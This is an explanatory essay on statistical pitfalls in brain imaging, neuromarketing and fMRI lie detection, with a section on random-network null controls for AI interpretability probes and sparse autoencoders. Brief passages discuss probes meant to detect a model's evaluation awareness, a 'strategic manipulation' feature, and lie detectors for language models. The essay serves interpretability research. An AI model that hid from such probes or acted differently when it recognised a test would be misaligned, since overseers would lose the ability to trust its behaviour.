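The flaw described in *Cluster failure* was serious but much narrower than the press reported. The paper originally cast doubt on "some 40,000 fMRI studies", and the press repeated that number. Nichols regretted it, and in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) he estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting. Another 13,000 or so had apparently made no correction. Even those 3,500 aren't all wrong, because a strong effect would pass a stricter test. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016)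 reexamined the real task studies that Eklund's team had used and concluded that most of their significant clusters were trustworthy, judged by false discovery rate.

Researchers can also get different answers from the same scans without making an obvious mistake. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams found a significant effect. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. A reader who saw a single positive paper on one of those five would not know that most teams would have reported no significant effect.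 Researchers who bet on the results, including members of the teams, expected far more positive findings than the teams reported.

The teams disagreed less than these figures suggest. Before anyone applied a threshold, most teams' brain maps were similar, and combining the maps gave significant results for eight of the nine hypotheses. Much of the disagreement came from turning a map into a yes-or-no answer. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that researchers show weaker activity in fainter colours instead of leaving those areas blank.

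Sample size is a harder problem for studies that compare people with each other. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used scans of about 50,000 people to measure how closely brain features track cognitive ability and mental health. In the main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01. The largest correlation that held up in new data was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. The typical imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, the 99% margin of error for a correlation is ±0.52, so two studies can easily find opposite effects by chance.

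Poor reliability is part of the reason. Marek's team compared the two halves of each person's resting scan and found that measures of how brain regions vary together correlated at only 0.39 in a dataset with six-minute scans. The correlation was 0.79 in a dataset with an hour of scanning per person, so more data from each person probably helps a lot. Reliability also depends on what researchers extract from the scan. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, cite a pattern for detecting pain that has a reliability of 0.84, although its developers trained it on as few as 20 people.

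Spisak's team also disputed the need for thousands of people. They combined many brain features into one prediction and tested it on people left out of the training data. Between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six traits they tried. They warn that the scans were unusually good and that the result may not generalise. Both teams agree that small samples can be enough to study changes within one person, such as going from no pain to pain. Marek's result therefore casts doubt mainly on reading stable traits from a scan.

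Neuroscientists have changed their methods in response. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) report in *Cluster failure revisited* that all three main packages now support permutation tests. Researchers can share raw scans on OpenNeuro and complete statistical maps on NeuroVault, so that others can redo an analysis. Some register their plans before they see the data. This stops them from choosing the analysis that gives the nicest answer, but it wouldn't have made the 70 teams agree, so Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several analyses on any complex dataset. Presentation has changed more slowly, and Taylor's team says few researchers have adopted the fainter colours.

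### Networks that have learned nothing

A dead fish is a weak control for a living brain because it doesn't breathe and has no pulse. When Eklund's team returned to their resting scans in 2018, they found false positives that even the permutation test had failed to control, apparently caused by this kind of bodily noise. The ideal control would be a living brain identical to the volunteer's except for lacking the mental process being studied, but nobody can make one. Anyone with a copy of a language model can make a close equivalent for that model by keeping the architecture and replacing the learned weights with random numbers. The randomized model is a computational null, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism researchers are looking for.

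In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, could look just as plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the test to language. The researchers fed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a version of BERT, an early language model, that had random weights and so had never learned any English. They averaged each sentence's activations and looked for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Many did at p < 0.05, and a simple probe classified the reviews better than chance.

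The correlations are the same kind of error as the salmon result, and the authors expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove them. The probe's success, however, isn't just luck. A network with random weights still turns the word "dreadful" into the same list of numbers each time, and its layers scramble that list without erasing it. Given labelled reviews, the probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with bad ones. The sentiment is therefore decodable from the activations, but it would be false to claim that the network had computed it. The salmon's voxels contained no information about the photographs, so the salmon is not an exact parallel for the probe.

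A better baseline than guessing is therefore the score that the same probe gets on random networks. If researchers make *B* random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained model, then

p = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, since beating all of them gives 1/21 ≈ 0.048. The authors used 100 in each of three experiments:

- Sentiment: with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.
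- Parts of speech: only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline that always gives the commonest answer.
- Geography: a probe on Pythia-160m, a small open model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it first represents each token, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the model.

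The sentiment result is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because a test can miss a real difference, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. The authors give a similar warning about parts of speech, which can often be identified from the words themselves. In the geography experiment, the model did learn something about where places are, since the embeddings came from training. But a researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

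### Good labels for random features

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of those models. They had another language model describe what activated each feature. They scored each description by how well the language model could use it to tell words that had activated the feature from words that hadn't.

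For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised copies overlapped. As a control, Heap's team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual list of numbers, and scores fell almost to chance. This is good evidence that much of the score comes from structure in the text. A random network preserves each word's identity, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word and the describer can label it correctly. The team suggest that random layers may also make activations sparser, and they leave open how much each explanation contributes.

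In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one word or a handful of words at every layer. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as we would expect if they tracked something more abstract. The usual score doesn't capture this difference, because a feature for the word "the" can score as well as a feature for irony. A high score for the "strategic manipulation" label in Claude Mythos Preview would likewise show only that the label predicts where the feature is active. To find out whether the feature tracks manipulation or just the vocabulary of manipulation, someone would need to test it on manipulative passages that avoid the obvious words and innocent passages that use them.

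Other experiments found a clearer gap between trained and random models. Heap's team cite earlier work in which the same kind of score separated the two in models with a single layer, and their own scores for random networks were relatively low in the smallest Pythia models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap's team point out that a particular concept in language tends to come up rarely, which suits a method that looks for rarely active features, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If that explains the chess result, random networks are most misleading on data such as language, where rare patterns in the input already correspond to meaningful concepts.

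### What a computational null can test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability into four kinds:

- Estimation error: the result depends on luck, such as which examples the researchers sampled, or on a missing correction. The salmon's voxels belong here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the system badly. A probe that looks for a single direction will do poorly if the model stores the information in a more complicated way.
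- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. The authors think this is the deepest problem, and a later section returns to it.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers measure whether sentiment is decodable and report that the network computes it.

More data reduces estimation error but can't fix a claim that doesn't match the evidence. A larger set of reviews would only make the probe on random BERT more convincing. Nulls help with such claims because each removes one possible source of the result, so the right null depends on the claim.

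| What researchers change | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels on the examples | Whether the probe could get its score by fitting chance patterns |
| Randomise all the weights | Whether the score depends on anything the model learned |
| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | Whether the layers add anything to the initial lists of numbers |
| Randomise one block of layers | Whether that block contributes |
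| Rotate the activations at random | Whether the finding depends on individual neurons (a simple probe should be almost unaffected) |
| Use a partly trained copy | When during training the result appears |

Most of these nulls take little compute, because researchers can make them from an existing model without retraining it. One objection is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The authors reply that many of the better methods, such as limiting how complicated a probe may be, are themselves statistical remedies. They don't ask for nulls in exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses. This seems right, provided nobody then reports the hypothesis as a finding.

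Beating a random network is still weak evidence that a probe works. Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness had learned the layout of test questions. Layout is plain from the text, so a probe on a randomised Llama would probably have done well too, which would have been a useful warning. But a trained model may also recognise which collection a prompt comes from, perhaps because the collection was in its training data, and a random network can't. A probe that relied on this would beat every random network without detecting whether the model represents the prompt as a test. To catch that mistake, researchers have to test the probe on prompts from other collections.

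## What did neuromarketing promise, and what survived testing?

In 2004, Read Montague and colleagues published brain scans of people drinking Coke and Pepsi. When people didn't know which drink they were getting, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked their preference in taste tests. Telling them that the drink was Coke changed their preferences and their brain activity. In *Uncovering Emotion*, a 2011 report for the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), Stipp and Woodard credit these experiments with bringing neuromarketing to prominence. The British neuromarketing agency Neurosense had already opened in 1999.

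### What the firms told their clients

NeuroFocus, a leading neuromarketing firm, recorded EEG while people watched advertisements. Nielsen, which measures television audiences, bought a minority stake in 2008. In an announcement printed in the trade magazine SHOOT, Nielsen promised insights into consumers' attitudes "about which they themselves may not even be fully aware". Nielsen (2011) announced in May that it had bought the rest of the firm, and listed attention, engagement and memory retention among NeuroFocus's measures. According to Next TV's *Nielsen Aquires NeuroFocus, Beats Out WPP Bid*, NeuroFocus said its new wireless headset could literally read people's minds, though this is the outlet's wording and the firm may have put it less strongly.

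Other firms made similar promises in profiles they wrote for Stipp and Woodard's report. Sensory Logic had staff study video of people's faces for seven core emotions, and offered to expose "a lack of authenticity" in what people said. Gallup & Robinson attached electrodes to facial muscles and described the response as "not subject to cognitive filtration by language or thought". Innerscope used a belt that recorded sweating, heart rate, breathing and movement, but not neural activity. It calculated "emotional engagement" with algorithms that it said were based on the mirror neuron system.

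These methods need very different amounts of interpretation. Eye tracking records where someone looks, which is close to what an advertiser wants to know about visual attention. Skin conductance rises with arousal, whether the person is delighted or annoyed. Facial coding and EEG require inferring a feeling from a muscle movement or an electrical rhythm. Of the eight firms profiled, only NeuroCompass relied mainly on fMRI, which it said could predict preference and willingness to buy. Most of the trade didn't use fMRI, so the newspaper articles about swing voters and iPhones gave a misleading picture of it.

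Many firms combined several signals into one score. For instance, a firm might calculate

engagement = *a* × (EEG signal) + *b* × (skin conductance) + *c* × (heart rate)

and keep the weights *a*, *b* and *c* secret. A client who sees only the total can't work out what raised it. The client can't compare it with the right answer either, because nobody has an independent record of how engaged each viewer was. Vendors replied that their conclusions agreed with clients' own measures of success. That would be good evidence if they had published all their predictions, including the failures, but Stipp and Woodard report that many vendors had published neither their methods nor their results in peer-reviewed journals.

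### Eight vendors and the same eight advertisements

The ARF, whose members include advertisers and broadcasters, set up the NeuroStandards project in 2010 because members couldn't judge these claims. It gave eight vendors the same eight television commercials, along with the advertisers' aims for each, and asked for the kind of report a paying client would get. Twelve specialists, including Russell Poldrack, assessed the reports. A panel of four senior academics then questioned the vendors in person. Some leading firms, including NeuroFocus, did not take part.

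The reviewers thought some of the methods had promise. They accepted that eye tracking, skin conductance and heart rate can measure visual attention and arousal accurately, and they praised Neuro-Insight, which used a variant of EEG, for a decade of peer-reviewed publications. They were much more critical of how vendors used the methods:

- Samples usually had fewer than 100 people and sometimes only 20. Vendors argued that they took many measurements from each person, but this doesn't show how much people differ from one another.
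- Most studies had no experimental comparison. A vendor could test a commercial with and without its music, for example, but typically tested one version and credited particular scenes with the response.
- EEG can time a signal to the millisecond, but a viewer may be reacting to the previous scene or anticipating the next one. The reviewers therefore doubted that vendors could value individual scenes as precisely as some suggested.
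- Several vendors withheld details that the reviewers considered necessary, even though everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement.

These vendors wouldn't explain their scores even to reviewers who had promised to keep the details confidential, which weakens the usual defence of secrecy, that rivals would copy the method. A vendor can also show that a score predicts sales without publishing its formula.

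Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015), most of whom had served as reviewers, analysed the vendors' results in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness* and concluded that the vendors' methods exposed "no common truth, no single scientific reality". In *From metric to model*, Ramsøy (2026), founder of the neuromarketing company Neurons, writes that the vendors' measures of engagement had little or no correlation with one another, and compares them to thermometers that give different readings in the same glass of water.

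The comparison can't establish which vendors were wrong. They tested different people in different places, which could account for some of the disagreement. Stipp and Woodard attribute most of the apparent contradictions to vendors using the same word for different measurements. This is a fair defence of the instruments, but an advertiser who buys one firm's engagement score still doesn't know what it measures. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary of the 2015 paper, the vendors' lack of transparency made it impossible to understand why the results differed.

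Varan's team wanted vendors to let others test their measures and to compete on the quality of their data, as opinion pollsters do. The ARF was more favourable. It advised advertisers to use the methods for ideas early in the creative process, even without tests of statistical significance, and called it "competitive folly" to put off learning about them. Using a weak signal to generate ideas is reasonable if someone tests the ideas afterwards. But advertisers were paying for this signal, and the project hadn't shown that it produced better ideas than talking to viewers.

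The project also produced a list of questions for buyers to ask about samples, validation, statistical tests and which findings are interpretation. Trade bodies have also written codes of conduct. Under the Neuromarketing Science and Business Association's code, members must not claim more for their findings than scientists accept, and must let clients audit how they collect and process data. An audit can confirm that a firm followed its own procedure, but not that the procedure measures engagement. Ramsøy finds the guidance from the ARF and from ESOMAR, an association of market researchers, useful on ethics and practice, but sees no technical way in it to assess the newest tools.

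### What happened to the trade

Neuromarketing continued as a business after these criticisms. Nielsen bought NeuroFocus two months after the ARF presented its first findings, and bought Innerscope in 2015. Larger companies apparently still saw a market, but the purchases are not evidence that the scores were valid. The Advertising Research Foundation (2024) later compared vendors again, this time 12 companies that measure attention to advertising.

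Neuromarketing's methods have changed more than its promises. Ramsøy describes fMRI as rare in commercial work because it is expensive and people have to come to the scanner. Firms now also use webcams, wristbands and consumer EEG headsets, which are cheaper but vary a lot in quality. The newest products use models trained on past recordings to predict how people will respond to an advertisement. A client uploads the advertisement and gets predicted scores for attention, emotion and memory within moments, without measuring anyone.

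A model like this inherits the problems of its training data. If two firms' engagement scores are uncorrelated, models trained on them will predict different things under the same name, however accurately each predicts its own firm's score. Ramsøy has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument also applies to Ramsøy's own firm. *Machine-learning/deep-learning methods in neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience* (Bilucaglia, Mainardi and Ramsøy, 2025) lists reverse inference, the older problem of inferring a feeling from a signal, among the field's persistent challenges.

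### Predicting what people buy

Brain activity can predict some behaviour. In *Neural predictors of purchases* (2007), Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned 26 people as they saw a product, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in reward, rose for products that people liked, and activity in the insula rose when the price was too high. The newspaper articles had taken insula activity as a sign of disgust and of love. Together with activity in a prefrontal region, these signals predicted purchases slightly better than people's ratings did alone.

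Companies are usually more interested in what millions of people who weren't scanned will do. In *A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (2012), Gregory Berns and Sara Moore scanned 27 adolescents while they listened to 15-second clips of songs by little-known artists, then added up the songs' sales over the next three years. Sales correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. The adolescents' ratings didn't predict sales.

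The same year, Emily Falk and colleagues reported a similar result for public health campaigns in *From neural responses to population behavior*. They scanned about 30 smokers watching advertisements from three television campaigns for a quit-smoking telephone line. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex correctly ranked the campaigns by how much calls increased after each one, while the smokers' own predictions did not. The team had picked the region in advance from earlier work on behaviour change, which strengthens the result. But three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess has a one in six chance of being right.

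Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) made a broader comparison in the second phase of the ARF's project. They tested 37 television advertisements on 277 people, with different groups answering questionnaires, having their eyes tracked, wearing EEG caps or lying in a scanner. For 26 of the advertisements, they also had an estimate of advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in how much advertising people see. The significant positive estimates averaged 0.14, meaning that 1% more advertising raises sales by 0.14%.

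Questionnaires predicted elasticity better than any other single method. The team then added each of the other methods to the questionnaires, one at a time. The table gives adjusted R², roughly the share of the differences between advertisements that the measures account for, with a penalty for using more measures, so adding a useless one can lower the figure.

| Measures used | People providing the added measure | Adjusted R² | *p* for the improvement |
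|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires alone | – | 0.54 | – |
| + word-association reaction times | 58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| + EEG | 29 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| + eye tracking | 29 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| + heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | 29 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| + fMRI | 29 | 0.86 | 0.011 |

Only fMRI added significantly to the questionnaires, and within fMRI only the ventral striatum did. This is encouraging because Berns and Moore had identified the same region in a study with different people and a different product. It is less encouraging for neuromarketing companies, which mostly sell the other methods. Those methods may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the team averaged each signal over 30 seconds, which lost the precise timing that EEG provides.

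The jump from 0.54 to 0.86 probably overstates the benefit of fMRI. The final model has 19 coefficients for only 26 advertisements, so it can fit chance patterns in the data even with the penalty, and the team didn't test it on new advertisements. Several of the elasticities were very uncertain, and correcting for the five comparisons raises the *p*-value to just over 0.05. The advertisements had also already aired, so the model explained past sales rather than predicting future ones.

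### The newest forecasts

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, asked why brain activity in a few people would predict a crowd's behaviour better than those people's own choices. They reused scans of 37 people choosing which crowdfunding projects to support and 40 people choosing which videos to watch. They then put the same choices to people online, 2,956 for the projects and 992 for the videos. The scanned people's choices accounted for 10% of the differences in the projects' popularity online, and their brain activity accounted for 25%. For videos, the figures were 0.5% and 22%. In both experiments, the predictive brain activity was again in the nucleus accumbens.

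Their explanation divides the value that person *i* places on option *o* into two parts:

value to person *i* of option *o* = shared value of *o* + personal value of *o* to *i*

The personal part might come from memories or circumstances that other people don't share. In a small group, or a group unlike the market, this part makes choices a poor guide to what everyone else will do. If the nucleus accumbens responds mostly to the shared part, its activity should predict the crowd's behavior better than choices do. This fits another of their findings, that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what individuals chose but not the online results.

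If this explanation is right, choices should also predict better when the two groups are alike, and in the crowdfunding experiment they did. Among the quarter of online participants most like the scanned group in age, income and similar traits, choices accounted for 19% of the differences and brain activity for 21%. Among the quarter least like them, choices accounted for 8% and brain activity for 23%. For videos, choices predicted badly in both quarters.

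This is good evidence that the signal is more than noise, but it may not be a good reason to buy scans. The team compared brain activity with the choices of the same 37 or 40 people, whereas a company could easily survey thousands of people online. The "markets" were also groups of volunteers answering questions, and their preferences correlated only weakly, at 0.12 and 0.24, with how the projects and videos had done in the real world.

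EEG would be cheaper, but there is less evidence for it. Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, recorded 28 people watching 14 pitches from the television programme Shark Tank, half of which had won funding. They measured frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in brain rhythm between the left and right sides of the forehead that researchers often interpret as a sign of motivation to approach something. Averaged over a whole pitch, it correlated at 0.66 with the money raised, compared with 0.46 for viewers' own predictions of whether the pitch would get a deal.

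With only 14 pitches, the difference between those two correlations could easily be luck, and Yun and colleagues call the study exploratory. They estimate that a study of this size would usually miss even a large effect. They also divided each pitch into 59 overlapping five-second windows and looked for ones in which the EEG predicted an outcome. At *p* < 0.05, about three windows should pass by chance, and because the windows overlap, false hits will tend to come in runs, like the clumps of voxels in the dead salmon. They found that asymmetry in the first few seconds of a pitch predicted online viewers' interest, but it did not predict at any point whether the pitch would get a deal. Frontal asymmetry was also one of the EEG measures that added nothing significant in Venkatraman's study. Someone should repeat the experiment with many more pitches and a window chosen in advance before an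 investor relies on frontal asymmetry.

High accuracy figures deserve similar caution. Bilucaglia and colleagues describe a study in which 33 people listened to 24 songs, 13 of them hits. A simple model identified hits from bodily signals with 69% accuracy, and a more complicated one reached 97%. But 23 correct answers out of 24 would be 96%, and 24 would be 100%, so the 97% must be based on something other than separate songs. A record company would want to know how often the model is right about songs that were not in its training data.

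### Why forecasts did better than names for feelings

Sales, phone calls and investments leave records, so a researcher can check whether a forecast was right even if nobody knows what the brain region does. A company that reports "engagement" or "anxiety" has no comparable record to check its readings against. This was the main reason for the reviewers' complaints about validation.

Venkatraman's team interpret activity in the ventral striatum as desire for the product. They may be right, but the link between that activity and sales is a predictive inference in Weiskopf's sense and doesn't depend on their interpretation. Ramsøy makes a similar distinction and argues that a system built only to predict an outcome should name that outcome and make no psychological claims. A company that says its system measures "cognitive load" has to show that it does.

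The label matters because clients act on it. Suppose a score correctly predicts that an advertisement will fail, and is labeled as a sign that the advertisement is too demanding. The client will simplify it. If the score was responding to boredom instead, the simpler version may do worse, even though the forecast was correct. To justify the advice to simplify, the vendor would need to vary how demanding an advertisement is while holding other things constant, and check that the score changes accordingly.

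A valid label still wouldn't guarantee a useful product. Researchers often validate measures on extremes. Ramsøy's example is a measure that can distinguish a funeral from a wedding but can't separate two competent commercials for the same product. Advertisers usually have to choose between commercials that similar.

### Why did buyers believe it?

One popular explanation is that people find pictures of brains persuasive. In *Seeing is believing*, David McCabe and Alan Castel (2008) gave students short articles with bad reasoning, such as a claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing maths both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture.

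In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Robert Michael and colleagues tried to replicate this result ten times, with nearly 2,000 people in total. They combined their data with the original results and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence.

Describing neuroscience in words seems to persuade people more than showing them brain images. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. People without expertise found the explanations more satisfying, especially the bad ones, but neuroscientists didn't. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015, and adding fMRI pictures to the neuroscience text made no further difference. A vendor may therefore gain more from mentioning the mirror neuron system than from showing a colourful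 scan. But the participants were mostly students and other volunteers judging short texts, and a company spending its advertising budget has more reason to be careful.

Buyers also had ordinary commercial reasons. They already doubted that people could explain their own emotions in surveys, and Varan's team say that vendors encouraged them to think biological measures were more reliable. Most clients lacked the training to check, and some didn't ask the questions they would have asked about a survey. Stipp and Woodard had seen neuromarketing reports that ignored whether the results were statistically significant. Clients also worried about their rivals. Before the project began, ARF members had been asking the foundation questions such as "Am I losing competitive advantage if I don't use it?"

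## How accurate was brain-scan lie detection, and why did courts refuse it?

Firms that sold engagement scores had no independent record to check them against. Lie detection looks easier to test, because researchers can tell volunteers when to lie and count how many lies a scan identifies. In 2006, two American companies began selling a service based on such experiments. No Lie MRI used methods from Daniel Langleben's group at the University of Pennsylvania. Cephos used methods developed by Andrew Kozel and colleagues, including Steven Laken, the company's president. The Scientist's *Watching the Brain Lie* describes No Lie MRI's demonstration video, in which a model lies about playing cards, and mentions a price of $10,000. No Lie MRI recommended its scans for insurance disputes, "risk reduction in dating" and increasing public trust in political leaders.

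### Cards, rings and a staged crime

The early experiments borrowed from the guilty knowledge test, in which an examiner shows a suspect several details of a crime and looks for a reaction to the one that only the culprit would recognise. Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues (2002), in *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception*, had each volunteer pick an envelope, which held $20 and the five of clubs. In the scanner, volunteers saw a series of cards and had to deny having the five of clubs. They could keep the money if a computer failed to identify their card. The team compared this lie with a truthful denial of the two of hearts. On average, across the 18 people in the analysis, lying produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, and no region was more active for the truth. The team inferred that telling the truth is the brain's baseline,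 which a liar has to suppress.

*Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI* (Langleben, Loughead and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a scan could catch an individual liar, which a difference between averages doesn't show. Male students each received two cards, denied having one and admitted having the other. A statistical model based on 14 brain regions classified 78% of the answers from 22 students correctly. It identified 76% of the lies (its sensitivity) and 80% of the truthful answers (its specificity). On four new students, it classified 153 of 200 answers correctly (76.5%) but identified only 69% of the lies.

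The new design also undermined the earlier explanation. With the two cards now about equally important to the students, no brain region was significantly more active for lies than for truths. Many regions were more active for truths, which also took longer (typically 0.81 seconds, against 0.72 for lies). The students pressed one button for "yes" and another for "no". Only the truthful card called for a "yes", so the "yes" button accounted for a tenth of the correct presses, and the model may partly have learned to detect a rare button press.

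Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, staged a theft in which volunteers took either a ring or a watch and then denied taking either. The team developed their method on 30 people, and it correctly identified the stolen object for 90% of 31 others. This was a good result, but everyone had stolen exactly one of the two objects, so the task was only to tell which denial was false, and guessing would have been right half the time. The experiment included no innocent people, so it could not measure how often the method would wrongly identify an innocent person as a thief.

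*Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) added an innocent group. Some volunteers damaged and stole compact discs that held incriminating video, and also collected an envelope from a researcher. The others did neither. Both groups had to say that they had collected the envelope and had not sabotaged anything, so the guilty lied about the sabotage and the innocent lied about the envelope. The researchers first gave everyone the ring-and-watch test and kept only the 25 of 36 people for whom it worked. Among those with a clear result on the sabotage questions, the scan caught all 9 guilty people but also flagged 10 of the 15 innocent ones as lying about the sabotage. One possible reason is that people attend to an accusation whether or not it is true.

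| Experiment | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langleben and colleagues, 2005 | 22 students | 78% of answers right (sensitivity 76%, specificity 80%) |
| The same model on new people | 4 students | 76.5% of answers right (sensitivity 69%, specificity 84%) |
| Kozel and colleagues, 2005 | 31 new people | Right object for 90%; no innocent people |
| Kozel and colleagues, 2009 | 9 guilty, 15 innocent | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 33% |

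The two groups drew opposite conclusions about how a scan could be used. Langleben's team thought it might confirm a suspicion, since their model was better at recognizing truthful answers than at catching lies. Kozel's team thought it could help clear a suspect but not incriminate one, because if a test catches every liar, anyone who passes must be honest. But their test was tried on only nine liars, and a test with a true sensitivity of 72% would still catch all nine about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). With that sensitivity and the specificity measured in the study, passing the test would lower the probability that a suspect is lying only from 50% to 46%.

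The volunteers in these experiments cooperated. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported a test that was right about every volunteer who followed the instructions. When volunteers used a simple method of resisting, accuracy fell to 33%. A test's accuracy on cooperative people is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a suspect with a strong reason to resist. This is not in itself a reason to abandon a lie detector, since people will always try to beat one.

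### What was the scanner detecting?

In most of these tasks, the answers labeled "lies" differed from those labeled "truths" in more than honesty, which an experimenter can easily overlook. Someone who has picked a card, a number or a ring remembers it and pays more attention to it than to the alternatives.

Jonathan Hakun and colleagues had three people choose a number, then scanned them as numbers appeared on a screen. The chosen number produced more activity in frontal and parietal regions both when people lied about it and when they just looked at it without answering. Matthias Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then showed them those and other items without asking anything that called for a lie. The memorised items activated several of the same regions that earlier experiments had linked to deception. Treating this activity as a sign of lying is the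 same kind of mistake as relying on Devbunova's first probe, which learned the layout of test questions instead of what it was meant to detect. Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have to guard against this mistake too.

Langleben and colleagues point out that the response to a remembered item could serve as a marker of concealed knowledge, even though it makes deception harder to study. An examiner using it would claim that a suspect recognises the murder weapon, for example, and would have to rule out innocent reasons for recognising it. The evidence for such a test was also uneven. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a 2012 overview, notes that studies with similar procedures had failed to fully replicate one another's group results, although most found more activity in the prefrontal cortex.

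Even when a test controls for attention and memory, many lies take more mental effort than the truth, because a liar has to remember two versions of events and hold one back. A scanner that detects effort will catch those lies. It will also flag an honest person who finds the truth hard to say, such as a witness describing an assault, and it may miss a liar who has practised.

### Volunteers and suspects

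In the 2002 experiment, volunteers lied at the researchers' request, with $20 at stake, and all of them denied feeling anxious. Langleben and colleagues acknowledged that a real lie involves more choice, risk and emotion. A suspect may also have repeated a lie to the police, a lawyer and a spouse before being scanned. In one early experiment, memorised lies produced less activity than spontaneous ones in nearly every region that the researchers had linked to deception.

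Some people may lie with less effort than others. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) measured blood oxygen near the surface of the brain by shining light through the skulls of 32 young adults. The method could pick out people who rarely lied but not people who often did. The experiment was small and used a cheaper technique than fMRI, but customers would presumably most want to catch frequent liars. Another group scanned criminal offenders with antisocial personality disorder and found that many did not show the usual frontal activity when they lied on instruction.

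Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied lies that people chose to tell, by giving them a chance to win money by misreporting whether they had correctly predicted a coin toss. People who claimed improbably many correct predictions had more activity in brain regions involved in self-control, both when they were apparently lying and when they honestly reported a loss. Honest people didn't show this pattern when they passed up a chance to cheat. The experiment is more realistic than one in which people are told to lie, but no one can say for certain which of a cheater's reported wins were false. Studies of freely chosen lies tend to have this problem, which makes it harder to test whether a scan can detect them.

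Later work has not solved these problems. In a blind comparison by Langleben's group, 28 people secretly wrote down a number between 3 and 8 and then tried to conceal it, once in a scanner and once during a polygraph test, which records sweating, breathing and heart rate. Experts who read the scans were 24% more likely to identify the number than experts who read the polygraph charts. This suggests the scanner can detect something the polygraph misses, at least when a volunteer is hiding an unimportant number.

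Reviews have mostly been cautious. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* (2017) notes that studies often claim accuracy of 90% or more but test willing, fairly relaxed people under controlled conditions. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021) cites an average test-retest reliability of 0.397 for fMRI during tasks, which is low for judging an individual. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) is more hopeful, suggesting that interrogators could show a suspect a picture of the crime scene and look for signs of familiarity, or look for the conflict between a lie and the truth. The second idea assumes that truth is the natural response, an assumption the 2005 experiment had called into question.

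### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a test that worked as well on suspects as on students could give misleading results if very few of the people who took it were lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council review of polygraph screening at government laboratories and agencies, gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90. The committee thought that real screening would almost certainly do worse.

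An examiner can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing. A low threshold catches more spies and accuses more innocent people.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
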